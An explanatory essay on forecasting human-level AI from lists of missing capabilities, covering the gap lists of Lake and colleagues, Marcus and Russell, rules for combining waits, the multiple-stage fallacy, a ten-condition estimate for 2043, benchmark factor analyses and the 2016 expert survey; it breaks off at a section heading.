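# Forecasting AI progress by listing missing capabilities: the track record

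## The lists made before 2020 and what their authors claimed

Gap enumeration is a way of judging how far off human-level AI is. A forecaster writes a gap list, which names the abilities or ideas that current AI lacks, then estimates the remaining distance from the number of entries and the difficulty of each. Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, not only at single tasks such as chess or labelling photographs.

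Several researchers published lists of what AI still lacked in the second half of the 2010s, when it was improving quickly at image recognition, speech recognition and board games. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, by four cognitive scientists (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), described the ingredients of human learning that machines lacked. In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) set out ten limits of that method, then the leading one in AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, named four missing breakthroughs in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. None of the three lists gave dates, but a reader can turn any of them into a forecast by assuming that many hard entries mean a long wait.

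### Why researchers counted gaps

Forecasters in the 2010s could extrapolate trends, above all in hardware. The writer Kurt Andersen, interviewing Russell for Aventine, cited the book's figure that computers had become a thousand trillion times faster since the early days. One forecasting method is to estimate the human brain's computing power and use such a trend to work out when machines will match it. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described that method when introducing his interview with Russell, and contrasted it with Russell's view that algorithms are a bigger bottleneck than hardware. If Russell is right, computers can exceed any estimate of the brain's computing power without producing human-level AI, because nobody yet knows what program to run.

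Russell (2022) later argued for this view in *If We Succeed*, pointing out that language systems took in thousands of times more text within a few days than any person has ever read, yet their understanding remained "brittle and often parrot-like". He therefore thought it overly optimistic to rely on more data or computing power alone. The argument is suggestive, but it shows only that the quantities tried so far had not been enough. When Andersen asked whether past progress owed more to hardware than to concepts, though, Russell answered that it was "a bit of both".

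Trend-watchers also lacked anything suitable to plot. In the same essay, Russell observed that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. Abilities that uneven do not fit on one scale of intelligence, so there is no curve to extend to the human level. A gap list needs no scale, because anyone who knows both a machine and a person can compare them and write down the differences. But the entries have no common unit, so a list of four is not necessarily closer to completion than a list of ten.

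This reflects a disagreement about whether scaling or a conceptual breakthrough closes a gap. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power while the method stays broadly the same. A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea that some capability supposedly requires, as opposed to more computing power, data or engineering. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, joked in 1977 that the job called for both: "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, as Russell quotes him. McCarthy estimated that it would take five to 500 years. The range is so wide because the conceptual breakthroughs have to come first and nobody can schedule them, whereas an engineering project has a budget and a schedule that people can at least argue about.

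### What stood on the lists

Lake and colleagues began with how quickly people learn. One of their test cases was Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo. The Deep Q-Network (DQN) had learned dozens of Atari games by deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. It practised Frostbite for about 924 hours of game time, almost 500 times as long as the professional gamer its developers compared it with, and reached less than 10% of the gamer's level in a controlled test. Later variants reached 83% and 96%, but they also needed very long practice. One of them was at about 46% after 231 hours and below 3.5% after two hours. Two of the researchers then watched two minutes of expert play and matched or beat the gamer's average score within 15 to 20 minutes of practice. This was an informal trial on two people who knew what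 they hoped to find, but the difference is large enough that it would remain even if the results were quite inaccurate.

The speed was only part of it. Asked to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by a small margin, a person who knows the game can simply do so, whereas the network would need retraining. From comparisons like these Lake and colleagues drew up their ingredients:

- **Intuitive physics.** Infants already expect objects to persist, to stay solid and to move along smooth paths, and this speeds up later learning.
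- **Intuitive psychology.** People read goals and beliefs into the behaviour of others, so a novice who sees an expert avoid the birds in Frostbite infers that birds are dangerous.
- **Compositionality.** People build new concepts out of familiar parts, for instance an unfamiliar vehicle out of wheels, a platform and handlebars.
- **Causality.** People explain what they see by modelling the process that produced it.
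- **Learning-to-learn.** Experience with earlier tasks makes a new, related task quicker to learn.
- **Fast inference.** People draw conclusions from rich mental models in a fraction of a second, possibly because they have learned shortcuts.
- **Planning combined with habit.** People plan with a model of the task when they need flexibility and fall back on quick, practised responses when they need speed.

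This was a research agenda. The authors wanted to build on the successes of neural networks and named recent work that they found promising, but they attached no date to any ingredient. They also wrote that "we did not intend our list to be complete". The largest omission was language, which they left out deliberately because they thought that it grows out of the other ingredients, although they also held that the full project must have language at its core. Anyone who counted entries to measure how far AI had to go would therefore have missed an ability that they considered central.

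They also proposed the ingredients only for AI that takes its inspiration from human thought, and said that their article had little bearing on AI built without that inspiration. In a footnote they quoted a passage from Russell's own textbook about how flight succeeded after engineers stopped imitating birds. A machine might do everything a person can do without doing it the way a person does, so human-level AI need not be human-like. The paper offers much better support for the claim that its ingredients matter for human-like AI than for the claim that human-level AI is out of reach without them.

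Lake and colleagues took no position on whether a machine should learn the ingredients or have them built in. Some researchers hoped that big enough datasets, rich enough tasks and enough computing power would produce equivalent abilities. Lake and colleagues thought this was worth exploring but were not sure it was realistic. They reasoned that evolution had produced the human starting point by varying the structure of the brain over millions of years, whereas ordinary training adjusts the strengths of connections inside a structure that researchers have fixed beforehand. Such training might fail however much data one supplied.

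Marcus wrote as a critic. He wanted to temper what he called "irrational exuberance" and to consider what the field needed next. His ten limits, which describe the systems of 2018 and some of which have since closed, were these:

1. **Data.** Deep learning needed thousands or millions of examples where a person can pick up an abstract relation from a single definition.
2. **Transfer.** What a system had learned often failed under small changes, such as a different height for the paddle in the Atari game Breakout.
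3. **Hierarchy.** Most language models treated a sentence as a string of words and had no direct way to represent clauses inside clauses.
4. **Open-ended inference.** Systems could find an answer that stood in a text, and did far worse when they had to combine sentences or add background knowledge.
5. **Transparency.** Developers could not readily explain an answer from the millions of numbers inside a network.
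6. **Prior knowledge.** Researchers had no straightforward way to give a network what people already knew, such as Newton's laws.
7. **Causation.** A network could learn that height and vocabulary go together in children without representing that growing up lies behind both.
8. **Stability.** The method suited worlds with fixed rules, such as the board game Go, better than politics or economics.
9. **Trust.** Systems that were right in most cases were easy to fool, and one took a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle.
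10. **Engineering.** Developers could not guarantee that a system which worked in one setting would work in the next.

As evidence, Marcus cited an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added misleading sentences to the passages in a reading test. The average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

Marcus traced many of his ten headings to one weakness, that networks generalise well near their training examples and badly beyond them. He illustrated this with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to return whatever number they were given, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled the training numbers and some new even numbers correctly, but given 15 they would return 14. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks did not learn to copy a 1 in the last place. Adding more units and layers made no difference. If one weakness lies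 behind most of a list, the number of items is a poor measure of how much work remains.

The entries also differ in kind. Open-ended inference is an ability that people have and the machines of 2018 lacked, whereas transparency is a convenience for users, and Marcus himself was unsure how much it would matter in the long run. An opaque machine could still match people at every cognitive task, so a count that weights both entries equally measures dissatisfaction with deep learning more than distance from AGI.

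The paper gives no date for AGI, and nine of its ten headings contain the words "thus far". Marcus did claim firmly that deep learning would need other techniques beside it. He suggested combining it with symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit rules and variables, and borrowing more from the psychology of children. He considered one alternative that needs no human labels, training a system to predict the next frame of a film, and judged that it would not by itself solve the problems on his list. His closest remark to a forecast was that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He could support this with his 2012 article, whose complaints about causal relationships, abstract ideas and logical inference he found largely still valid after five years of rapid progress elsewhere.

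Russell's list is the shortest and the most explicit about breakthroughs. In an undated interview about the book, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he gave the four that were still missing:

- **Language and common sense.** A system should really understand human language, beyond a superficial level.
- **Cumulative learning of concepts and theories.** It should use what it knows to learn from new information, and not start from scratch each time.
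- **Planning over long time scales.** It should work at many levels of abstraction, from a small turn of the steering wheel up to a successful career.
- **Management of its own thinking.** It should direct its computation towards whatever is useful for the task at hand.

Russell considered long-term planning the most important missing capability. He said that the Go program AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, but that even a drive to work involves tens of millions of motor control decisions, and that people cope because they do not plan at that level.

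The book containing the list is mainly about how to keep control of machines more capable than people, and the list is secondary. In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Russell answers colleagues who thought the danger too distant to worry about. He replies that when to start preparing also depends on how long the preparation takes, and that nobody who saw an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start. This argument let him accept that several breakthroughs were missing and still call for immediate work on control. Wiblin's summary for 80,000 Hours presents the breakthroughs as the most obvious and necessary ones, and leaves open how long they will take and whether others will be needed.

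### Agenda, criticism and forecast

Along with his list, Russell warned in getAbstract that although human-level AI was several breakthroughs away, breakthroughs "can happen overnight". He gave the example of Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, who declared on September 11, 1933, that extracting energy from atoms was impossible. The next day, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction set off by neutrons, which is the basis for extracting that energy.

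The example is one case, picked because it is extreme, so it can't support a forecast of early arrival or show how often a missing concept turns up within a day, a decade or a century. Szilard also had only an idea on September 12, and the engineering of a reactor still lay ahead. But the example shows that a leading expert's confidence that something cannot be done may carry no information about how soon somebody will see how to do it. The same holds for an entry on a gap list. "Nobody knows how to do this" describes present knowledge, and it is equally true one day and fifty years before the discovery. Human Journey's *Human Compatible*, a short note on the book, also concludes that it is unsafe to assume general AI is very far off, because sudden breakthroughs are unpredictable.

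Russell once gave a rough date, but he didn't base it on his list. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, retells the episode from the book. Asked at a World Economic Forum meeting when superintelligent AI might arrive, Russell guessed, strictly off the record, that it would be within his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* published an article citing his remarks, with pictures of Terminator robots. But in 2022 Russell wrote that the breakthroughs were "inherently unpredictable" and that McCarthy's range of five to 500 years still held.

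A research agenda sets out problems that are worth working on, and it succeeds if the work turns out to be fruitful, however long that takes. A forecast, such as those researchers gave in the 2016 survey, assigns a date or a probability to a specific event, and later events can show it to be wrong. Criticism of a method is a claim that the method has certain faults or cannot do certain things, and the test is whether somebody gets the method to do those things.

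Contemporary readers interpreted the lists differently. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) restated Marcus's limits as critical challenges and compared them with a survey by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, from the first round of the debate. This places Marcus in a line of sceptics. Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed the same critique to point to paths for future research, treating it as an agenda. A publisher-style description on Human Journey promised an outline of the breakthroughs that "still have to happen" before superhuman AI. This wording presents Russell's best guess as a set of fixed preconditions, which makes it easy to read the list as a measure of how long superhuman AI will take.

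Inferring a date for human-level AI from an undated list requires an assumption about how long new ideas take to arrive. An undated entry can contain three claims: current AI lacks an ability, human-level AI needs it, and getting it takes a new idea. The assumption about timing can be wrong even if all three claims are right, and vice versa. Suppose an author says that causal reasoning needs a conceptual breakthrough, and scaling then delivers it. The author was wrong about the means, but a reader who inferred that human-level AI was fifty years away may still prove right if other obstacles take that long. Now suppose every entry on the list did need its own new idea, and researchers found all of them within three years. The reader's date would then be wrong by decades even though every claim on the list was right.

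## How a list is turned into a date, and why dependence between items matters

To get a date from a list of missing capabilities, a forecaster has to estimate how long each one will stay missing and choose a combination rule, the assumption that turns those estimates into a single date. The choice of rule can move the date by decades, even when nobody disputes the individual estimates.

### Four ways to combine the waits

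A list might contain four gaps, each of which would take ten years to close on average. If each wait follows an exponential distribution, the chance of a breakthrough in the coming year stays the same however long researchers have already worked on the problem. This assumption fits Russell's view that breakthroughs are inherently unpredictable, because a forecaster can learn nothing from past effort about how much longer the work will take. If the average wait is m years, the chance that a gap closes within t years is 1 − e^(−t/m), where e is about 2.718. For one gap with an average wait of ten years, the chance of closure within ten years is 63%. It is above 50% because a few very long waits pull the average up.

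Perhaps researchers can start on a gap only after closing the one before it. For instance, a system may have to understand language before it can learn theories from books. The total wait is then T = T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + T₄, which averages 40 years. The chance that all four gaps close within ten years is 2%.

If different teams work on the four gaps at the same time and none depends on another, the date is when the last one closes, so T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄). On average, the first gap closes after 10/4 years, the second takes another 10/3 years, the third another 10/2 and the last another 10. The average total is 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or 20.8 years. Each gap has a 0.63 chance of closing within ten years, so the chance that all four do is 0.63⁴, or 16%.

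A common cause is one development that closes several gaps together. If the same advance closes all four, there is only one wait, so the average time to finish is ten years and the chance of finishing within ten years is 63%.

Real lists may well fall between these cases. In a mixed case, each gap can close in two ways. A new idea from research aimed at that gap may close it, after 20 years on average. Or a general advance, such as a much larger model, may close every gap that is still open, also after 20 years on average. Each gap still takes ten years on average to close, because either route is enough. All four take 16 years on average, with a 41% chance of closing within ten.

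| Assumption about the gaps | Average wait, four gaps | Average wait, eight gaps | Chance that four close within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 40 years | 80 years | 2% |
| In parallel, independent | 20.8 years | 27.2 years | 16% |
| In parallel, half the progress shared | 16 years | 17.8 years | 41% |
| One common cause | 10 years | 10 years | 63% |

Every row uses the same estimate for a single gap. In the middle columns, doubling the list doubles the wait if researchers must close the gaps in order, but adds less than two years if half the progress is shared. In that mixed case, the average wait never exceeds 20 years, however long the list. A reader who takes Marcus's ten limits to mean a longer wait than Russell's four breakthroughs is therefore assuming, knowingly or not, that the waits add up, although Marcus himself traced many of his ten to one weakness.

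Forecasters have used the rule that the slowest item sets the date. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, describes one such model in a review of published forecasts. The model estimates when whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain, might be achieved. This would need enough computing power, a project with enough money to buy it, sufficiently detailed brain scans, and enough neuroscience to run the result. The model gives each ingredient a range of possible dates, draws dates from those ranges many times, and records the last one in each draw. The median of these last dates was 2064. Epoch AI points out that the model treats the ingredients as independent, although better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience. If progress on one ingredient does speed up another, the last one tends to arrive earlier than the model implies, just as 20.8 years falls to 16 in the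 table.

### Estimating how fast ideas arrive

The figure of ten years in the illustration is invented. To estimate a real one, a forecaster can count past discoveries, work out how many were made per year, and assume that rate will continue. The Median Group, a small research group, built an interactive model of this kind. It counts insights, meaning advances in understanding that let machines do more without extra resources such as computing power.

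According to Epoch AI, the model's makers collected insights at least as significant as the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1997 design that lets a neural network retain information over long sequences. They fitted a straight line to the running total since 1945 and assumed that insights would keep arriving at that pace. The user then supplies a probability distribution for the fraction of all necessary insights that researchers have already found.

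Let n be the number of insights so far, r the number per year, and f the fraction already found. The total needed is n/f, so the remaining wait is n × (1 − f) / (f × r) years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have found 80 insights in 80 years. If that is half of what they need, they have 80 years to go. If it is 90%, they have about nine years, and if it is 10%, they have 720. The forecast depends mostly on f, which has to be guessed because the historical record only provides n and r.

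Users with no firm view about f can choose a Pareto distribution, which gives substantial weight to very large totals. In one version, the chance that the total exceeds k times the number of insights already found is k^(−a), where the user picks a. With a = 0.25, there is an 84% chance that researchers need more than twice as many insights as they have, and a 50% chance that they need more than sixteen times as many. At a steady pace, another 80 years of work would then give only a 16% chance of success, and the median would be 1,200 years away. These values are illustrative but close to the results in Epoch AI's review, which lists a 15% chance of transformative or general AI by 2100 and a median after the year 3000. A distribution with a tail this long produces a late median even when insights arrive every year, so the late median need not reflect any evidence that ideas are arriving slowly.

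Epoch AI also questions the straight line. The pace of discovery may drop if researchers made the easy discoveries first, or it may rise as investment grows. Its staff divided weight among five explicit models according to how much they trusted each one. On average, they gave the insight model 0.03, and they gave 0.50 to a model that estimates how much computing power a brain-like system would need. These weights are opinions and don't show that the insight model is wrong.

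The forecast can also depend on what counts as one insight. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, could count as one insight or as several, since it combined attention, residual connections and layer normalisation, each of which researchers had already published. Splitting every past insight in two doubles both n and r, so the wait stays the same, provided the forecaster has guessed f separately. The wait does change if the forecaster divides a count of future gaps by a rate of past insights. At one LSTM-sized insight a year, Russell's four breakthroughs would take four years if each needed one such insight, and 40 if each needed ten. Russell didn't say how many each would need, and it is hard to see how anyone could work that out in advance.

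The model also makes an assumption about dependence between items. Fitting a straight line to the running total of insights assumes that researchers reach them one at a time and at a steady pace, as in the first row of the table. If a larger AI model closes three gaps without any new insight, the count stays the same even though fewer gaps remain.

### The dispute over multiplying probabilities

Forecasters can also skip the waits. They fix a date, estimate the chance that each condition holds by then, and multiply. For four conditions A, B, C and D, the formula is

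P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

This multiplication rule is a theorem of probability and holds for any events, whether or not they depend on each other. Assumptions about dependence only change the conditional probabilities being multiplied, so all four rules in the table of average waits fit the theorem. With a ten-year deadline and a common cause, the four factors are 63%, 100%, 100% and 100%, because the advance that closes one gap closes the rest. If the gaps are independent, each factor is 63%. If researchers must close the gaps in order, the factors are 63%, 42%, 30% and 24%, because each closure uses up some of the ten years.

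Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, calls one way of getting those conditional probabilities wrong the "multiple-stage fallacy". Jeff Kaufman quotes his description in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people multiply absolute probabilities where they need conditional ones. He adds that even people who know the rule do not revise their beliefs far enough when they only imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded. He also says people overlook alternative routes that make some of the listed stages unnecessary. Finally, people favour middling probabilities, so anyone can push the product towards zero by listing enough stages, and a sceptic has a motive to do so.

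His leading example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver imagined six stages with a 50% chance at each, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) recount in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is evidently stronger than the forecaster believed at the start, so his chance of surviving the sixth is above 50%.

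The same thing happens with gaps, even if they have no cause in common. Suppose a forecaster does not know whether the average wait for a gap to close is three years or 30, and considers both equally likely. The chance that any one gap closes within ten years is then 62%. But if the first one does, the three-year average becomes more likely, and the chance for the second rises to 81%. The chance rises to 91% for the third and 95% for the fourth, if the earlier ones have closed. Multiplying these four figures gives a 44% chance that all four gaps close within ten years. A forecaster who treats the gaps as independent and uses 62% for each gets only 15%. McCarthy's range of five to 500 years expresses far more uncertainty about pace than this example, so anyone who accepts it should sharply raise their estimates for the remaining gaps each time one closes.

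Even if the stages are independent, multiplying their probabilities can give a low overall probability. Ten stages at 90% each give a 35% chance of completing all ten, and ten at 80% give 11%. For an even chance overall, the stages must average 93%, and few people are comfortable assigning ten probabilities that high for a technology that does not exist.

Kaufman replied because Yudkowsky had used one of his forecasts as a bad example. In it, Kaufman had estimated the odds that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death can later be revived. He wrote that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and had looked for alternative routes but found none that mattered. He accepted that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and called this a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. But he thought the method was useful in general, because it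 makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid underestimating how much has to go right. He also argued that two alleged failures were too few to condemn it.

Kaufman's example of success is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many visitors will complete each step towards a purchase. The example is fair, but it depends on data that AI forecasters don't have. A shop can observe the conditional probability directly by counting how many of the customers who reached the payment page then paid. A forecaster has no set of past cases in which machines mastered language, and so has to imagine how often they would go on to master long-term planning, a step Kaufman conceded is difficult.

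### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this dispute but still multiplied the probabilities. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had done well in several forecasting competitions. They entered their paper in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

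The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this transformative AGI and read the definition strictly. They required the systems to exist and be working on a large scale by 2043, for at most $25 an hour including any robot bodies. This target is well beyond matching people at cognitive tasks, because an AI as intelligent as a person would not qualify if it were too expensive to replace most workers.

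They estimated each of the following on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold:

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | not applicable |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 90% |
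| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| **All conditions together** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

Only the first two conditions resemble entries on a gap list. For the first, which concerns algorithms, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders looked at tasks on which AI had made slow progress, such as simulating a roundworm with 302 neurons. After a decade of work, the simulated worm had still not learned to crawl or eat. The second condition is included because people acquire many skills over years by acting and seeing the consequences, and an AI that took as long to learn each skill would arrive too late.

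The lowest number, 16%, is for hardware. They estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more than that. They judged computers about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and expected them to improve by at most about a hundredfold within 15 years. On those assumptions, AGI would be cheap enough only if it needed much less computation than a brain.

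The first two conditions have a combined probability of 24%. The next three reduce it to about 1%, and the five possible derailments reduce that to 0.4%. The low final figure therefore comes mostly from costs, factories, robots and politics. The paper gives researchers nearly a one-in-four chance of having both missing ideas by 2043, so anyone who cites the headline figure as evidence that those ideas are far away has misread it.

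Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves wrote that any framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they argued that theirs was fair because its steps are generic and do not depend on any particular algorithm. They also said that their conditional probabilities differ from the unconditional ones, because a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today. Some of the dependence they assumed makes success less likely, because machines that can think and talk would alarm governments and rival powers, raising the odds of regulation and war.

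As a check, they also applied the framework to 2100 and got 41%, which rebuts the objection that it can only produce tiny numbers. This doesn't show that the inputs for 2043 are right, because the inputs for 2100 are also their own judgments. Most of the 2100 inputs are higher for the same reason, which is that eighty years leave time to recover from a war or build the factories.

They invite readers to change the numbers in their paper. A reader who thinks some conditions are unnecessary can set them to 100%. Removing the robot condition leaves the result below 1%, and removing the $25 limit as well raises it to about 4%. A reader who thinks a group of conditions will either all be met or all fail would keep the least likely one and set the others to 100%. If the five technical conditions form one such group and the five derailments another, only 16% and 70% remain, and their product is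 11%. That is 28 times the original figure and within the judges' range.

Total dependence of that kind is an extreme assumption, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would answer that their numbers already allow for some dependence. But there is reason to think they did not allow for enough. They named the amount of computation that AGI needs as the largest uncertainty in their 46% for chip production, and it also affects their 16% for running costs. If AGI runs for under $25 an hour, it probably needs relatively little computation, and therefore fewer chips. Once that condition is met, 46% for chip production looks low, although nobody can say by how much without redoing their calculation.

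The risk of derailment depends on how early transformative AGI would otherwise arrive, because a war in 2040 cannot prevent something that happened in 2035. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged this. They expected transformative AGI, if it came by 2043, to come near the end of the period, and they told readers who expect it within five or ten years to lower the derailment probabilities substantially.

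The list also includes five events that could delay success but none that could bring it forward. Suppose there is a 2% chance that something drastic, such as a crash programme by a major government, produces transformative AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise have missed the date. That alone would contribute about five times as much probability as the entire cascade. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did consider one accelerator, AI that speeds up its own development, but thought it unlikely to matter enough in time. Their main evidence was that steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, and computer chips helped engineers design better chips, yet neither loop produced sudden, explosive growth. These precedents give reason for caution, but they are weak evidence about a machine that can do researchers' thinking, because steam engines and computer chips could not.

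In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that 0.4% is less extreme than it seems. They list 22 ways the next two decades could go, two of which include transformative AGI, so a neutral starting point would be 9%. They admit that a list with the proportions reversed would give 91%. The count of possible futures, like the count of past insights, depends on how finely the author divides them.

### Whether capabilities rise together

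So far the amount of dependence has been an assumption. But researchers have relevant data, because many language models have been tested on the same benchmarks, or standard tests. If each ability had a separate cause, a model's score on one benchmark would be little help in predicting its score on another.

Factor analysis measures how strongly the scores move together. In the simplest version, each model i has one hidden ability gᵢ, and its score on test j is λⱼ × gᵢ plus a remainder specific to that test, where λⱼ is called the test's loading. If the scores are standardised, λⱼ² is the share of the variation on test j explained by the hidden ability, and the average of these squares is the share explained across the whole set of tests.

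That share is large in most of the published work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, using data from the comparison service Artificial Analysis. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) also reports 75% for eight tests in Danish, and found close to one significant factor in collections of Scandinavian and English tests. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Danish one comes from principal component analysis, a related method whose components mix variation shared across tests with variation specific to each test.

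Earlier results were less clear-cut. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance across twelve tests, but a model with only that factor did not fit the data well, and the researchers had to add a second, weaker factor for knowledge, reading and writing. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that that study sampled only 29 models and that comprehension correlated with the other two factors at 0.43 and 0.51. The abilities in that sample were therefore related but far from identical.

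Scaling is the obvious candidate among the many possible sources of a general factor. The best evidence for it is in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), which extracted a few main components from the scores of many publicly accessible models. The first is a weighted average of all the tests, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within each family of models, every tenfold increase in the computing power used in training raises a given component by about the same amount. Models in one family usually share a design and a type of training data and differ mainly in size, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of scale than comparing models from different companies would.

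Size still leaves much of the variation across model families unexplained. In the 29-model sample, the comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a network), which corresponds to about half of the factor's variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites a curved relationship with parameter count that explains just 25% of the variation in the general factor across twelve tests. Parameter count is only a rough measure of scale because it leaves out the amount of training data, but these figures don't support treating size as the single cause of everything the tests measure.

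### Abilities that lag, and what correlation leaves open

A general factor that explains 75% of the variance leaves 25% for everything else, including the strengths and weaknesses of individual models. For example, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* has separate components for reasoning and programming, so two models with the same general score can differ in mathematics. The choice of tests also limits what a factor can reveal. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its 75% figure partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing, and proposes tests of distinct, basic cognitive tasks to find abilities that the usual benchmarks miss.

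Driving lagged noticeably in the years when language and games advanced fastest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive. They graded 27 as too optimistic and could not yet grade the other four. They picked the predictions to make a point, so the proportion doesn't measure how forecasters do in general, but their explanation is useful. AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess in nine hours because a computer can simulate a move and score a result at almost no cost. A self-driving company has to run a fleet of real cars for years to collect experience. An ability can therefore lag because practice is slow and expensive, even if it needs no separate conceptual breakthrough.

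Scores can also be correlated without a common cause of the kind in the four-gap example. A rich company can buy more computing power, hire separate teams for mathematics and coding, and pay experts to write training examples in both. Its models will then beat a poor company's models on every test, even though each improvement took separate work. Similarly, wealthy countries have better roads and hospitals than poor ones, but building roads doesn't improve the care in hospitals.

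Time can produce the same effect. Newer models score higher on most tests, so any two tests will correlate in a sample that spans several years, even if unrelated discoveries raised their scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) therefore removes the part of each benchmark score that a model's release date predicts, and for some models also the part that training compute predicts, then repeats the factor analysis on what remains. The factors left after the adjustment for date are still strongly correlated, so release date does not explain all of the connection between abilities. However, if scale was the common cause and grew year by year, removing the effect of date also removes part of that cause.

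A more serious limitation for a gap list is that factor analysis can only use tests on which models' scores differ. If every model scores zero on a task, the task contributes nothing to any factor, but these are the tasks that belong on a list of missing capabilities. The published factors describe abilities that at least some models already have to some degree, so a forecaster who applies them to the remaining gaps must assume that those gaps will behave like the ones that have started to close.

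Even a perfect correlation between skills would not determine when the last gap closes. Suppose one general ability drives four skills, and it starts at zero and rises by one unit a year. If the four gaps close when it reaches 2, 5, 9 and 30, the skills improve together, but the first three gaps close within nine years and the last stays open for another 21.

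## How the dated milestones of the 2016 survey turned out

The lists by Lake and colleagues, Marcus and Russell carry no dates, so nobody can score them as forecasts. A survey from the same period is easier to test because its organisers asked researchers when AI would manage each of 32 tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that they contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences in May and June 2016 and received 352 replies (21%). The tasks were milestones, described precisely enough for an outsider to say whether AI had done them. They ranged from folding laundry and winning at poker to writing a bestseller and proving new theorems.

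### What the researchers forecast

The organisers published the full wording and the median answers in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They counted a task as feasible once a lab with top resources would need less than a year to get a machine to do it, whether or not any lab wanted to. This kept commercial interest out of the forecasts but made them harder to check, because if no lab builds a champion Angry Birds player, for example, nobody learns whether one was feasible.

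Each respondent saw four milestones, picked at random. The organisers asked some respondents how many years it would take for each milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the others how likely each milestone was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same probability curve, yet they differed. The first group thought AI would have a 50% chance of being able to compose a top-40 song within ten years, while the second put the chance at 27.5%.

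The ten years ended in mid-2026, so the difference between the two wordings now affects what counts as a good forecast. Under the first wording, 28 of the 32 milestones had at least an even chance of being feasible by then, against 16 under the second. The ten-year probabilities from the second wording add up to about 13 expected milestones. The first wording implies at least 18, because nine milestones had at least a 90% chance by the tenth year and another 19 had at least a 50% chance. Grace and colleagues averaged the answers to the two wordings and found that researchers expected 20 of the 32 within ten years.

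The individual medians are also based on few answers. As few as 24 researchers considered some milestones, and only about half of them saw any one wording of the question.

How the answers are combined can move a date even further. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave early 2025 as the date by which AI had an even chance of beating professional testers at all Atari games. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the 2016 answers using the median of the curves' parameters and got late 2033.

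### Levermore's scoring

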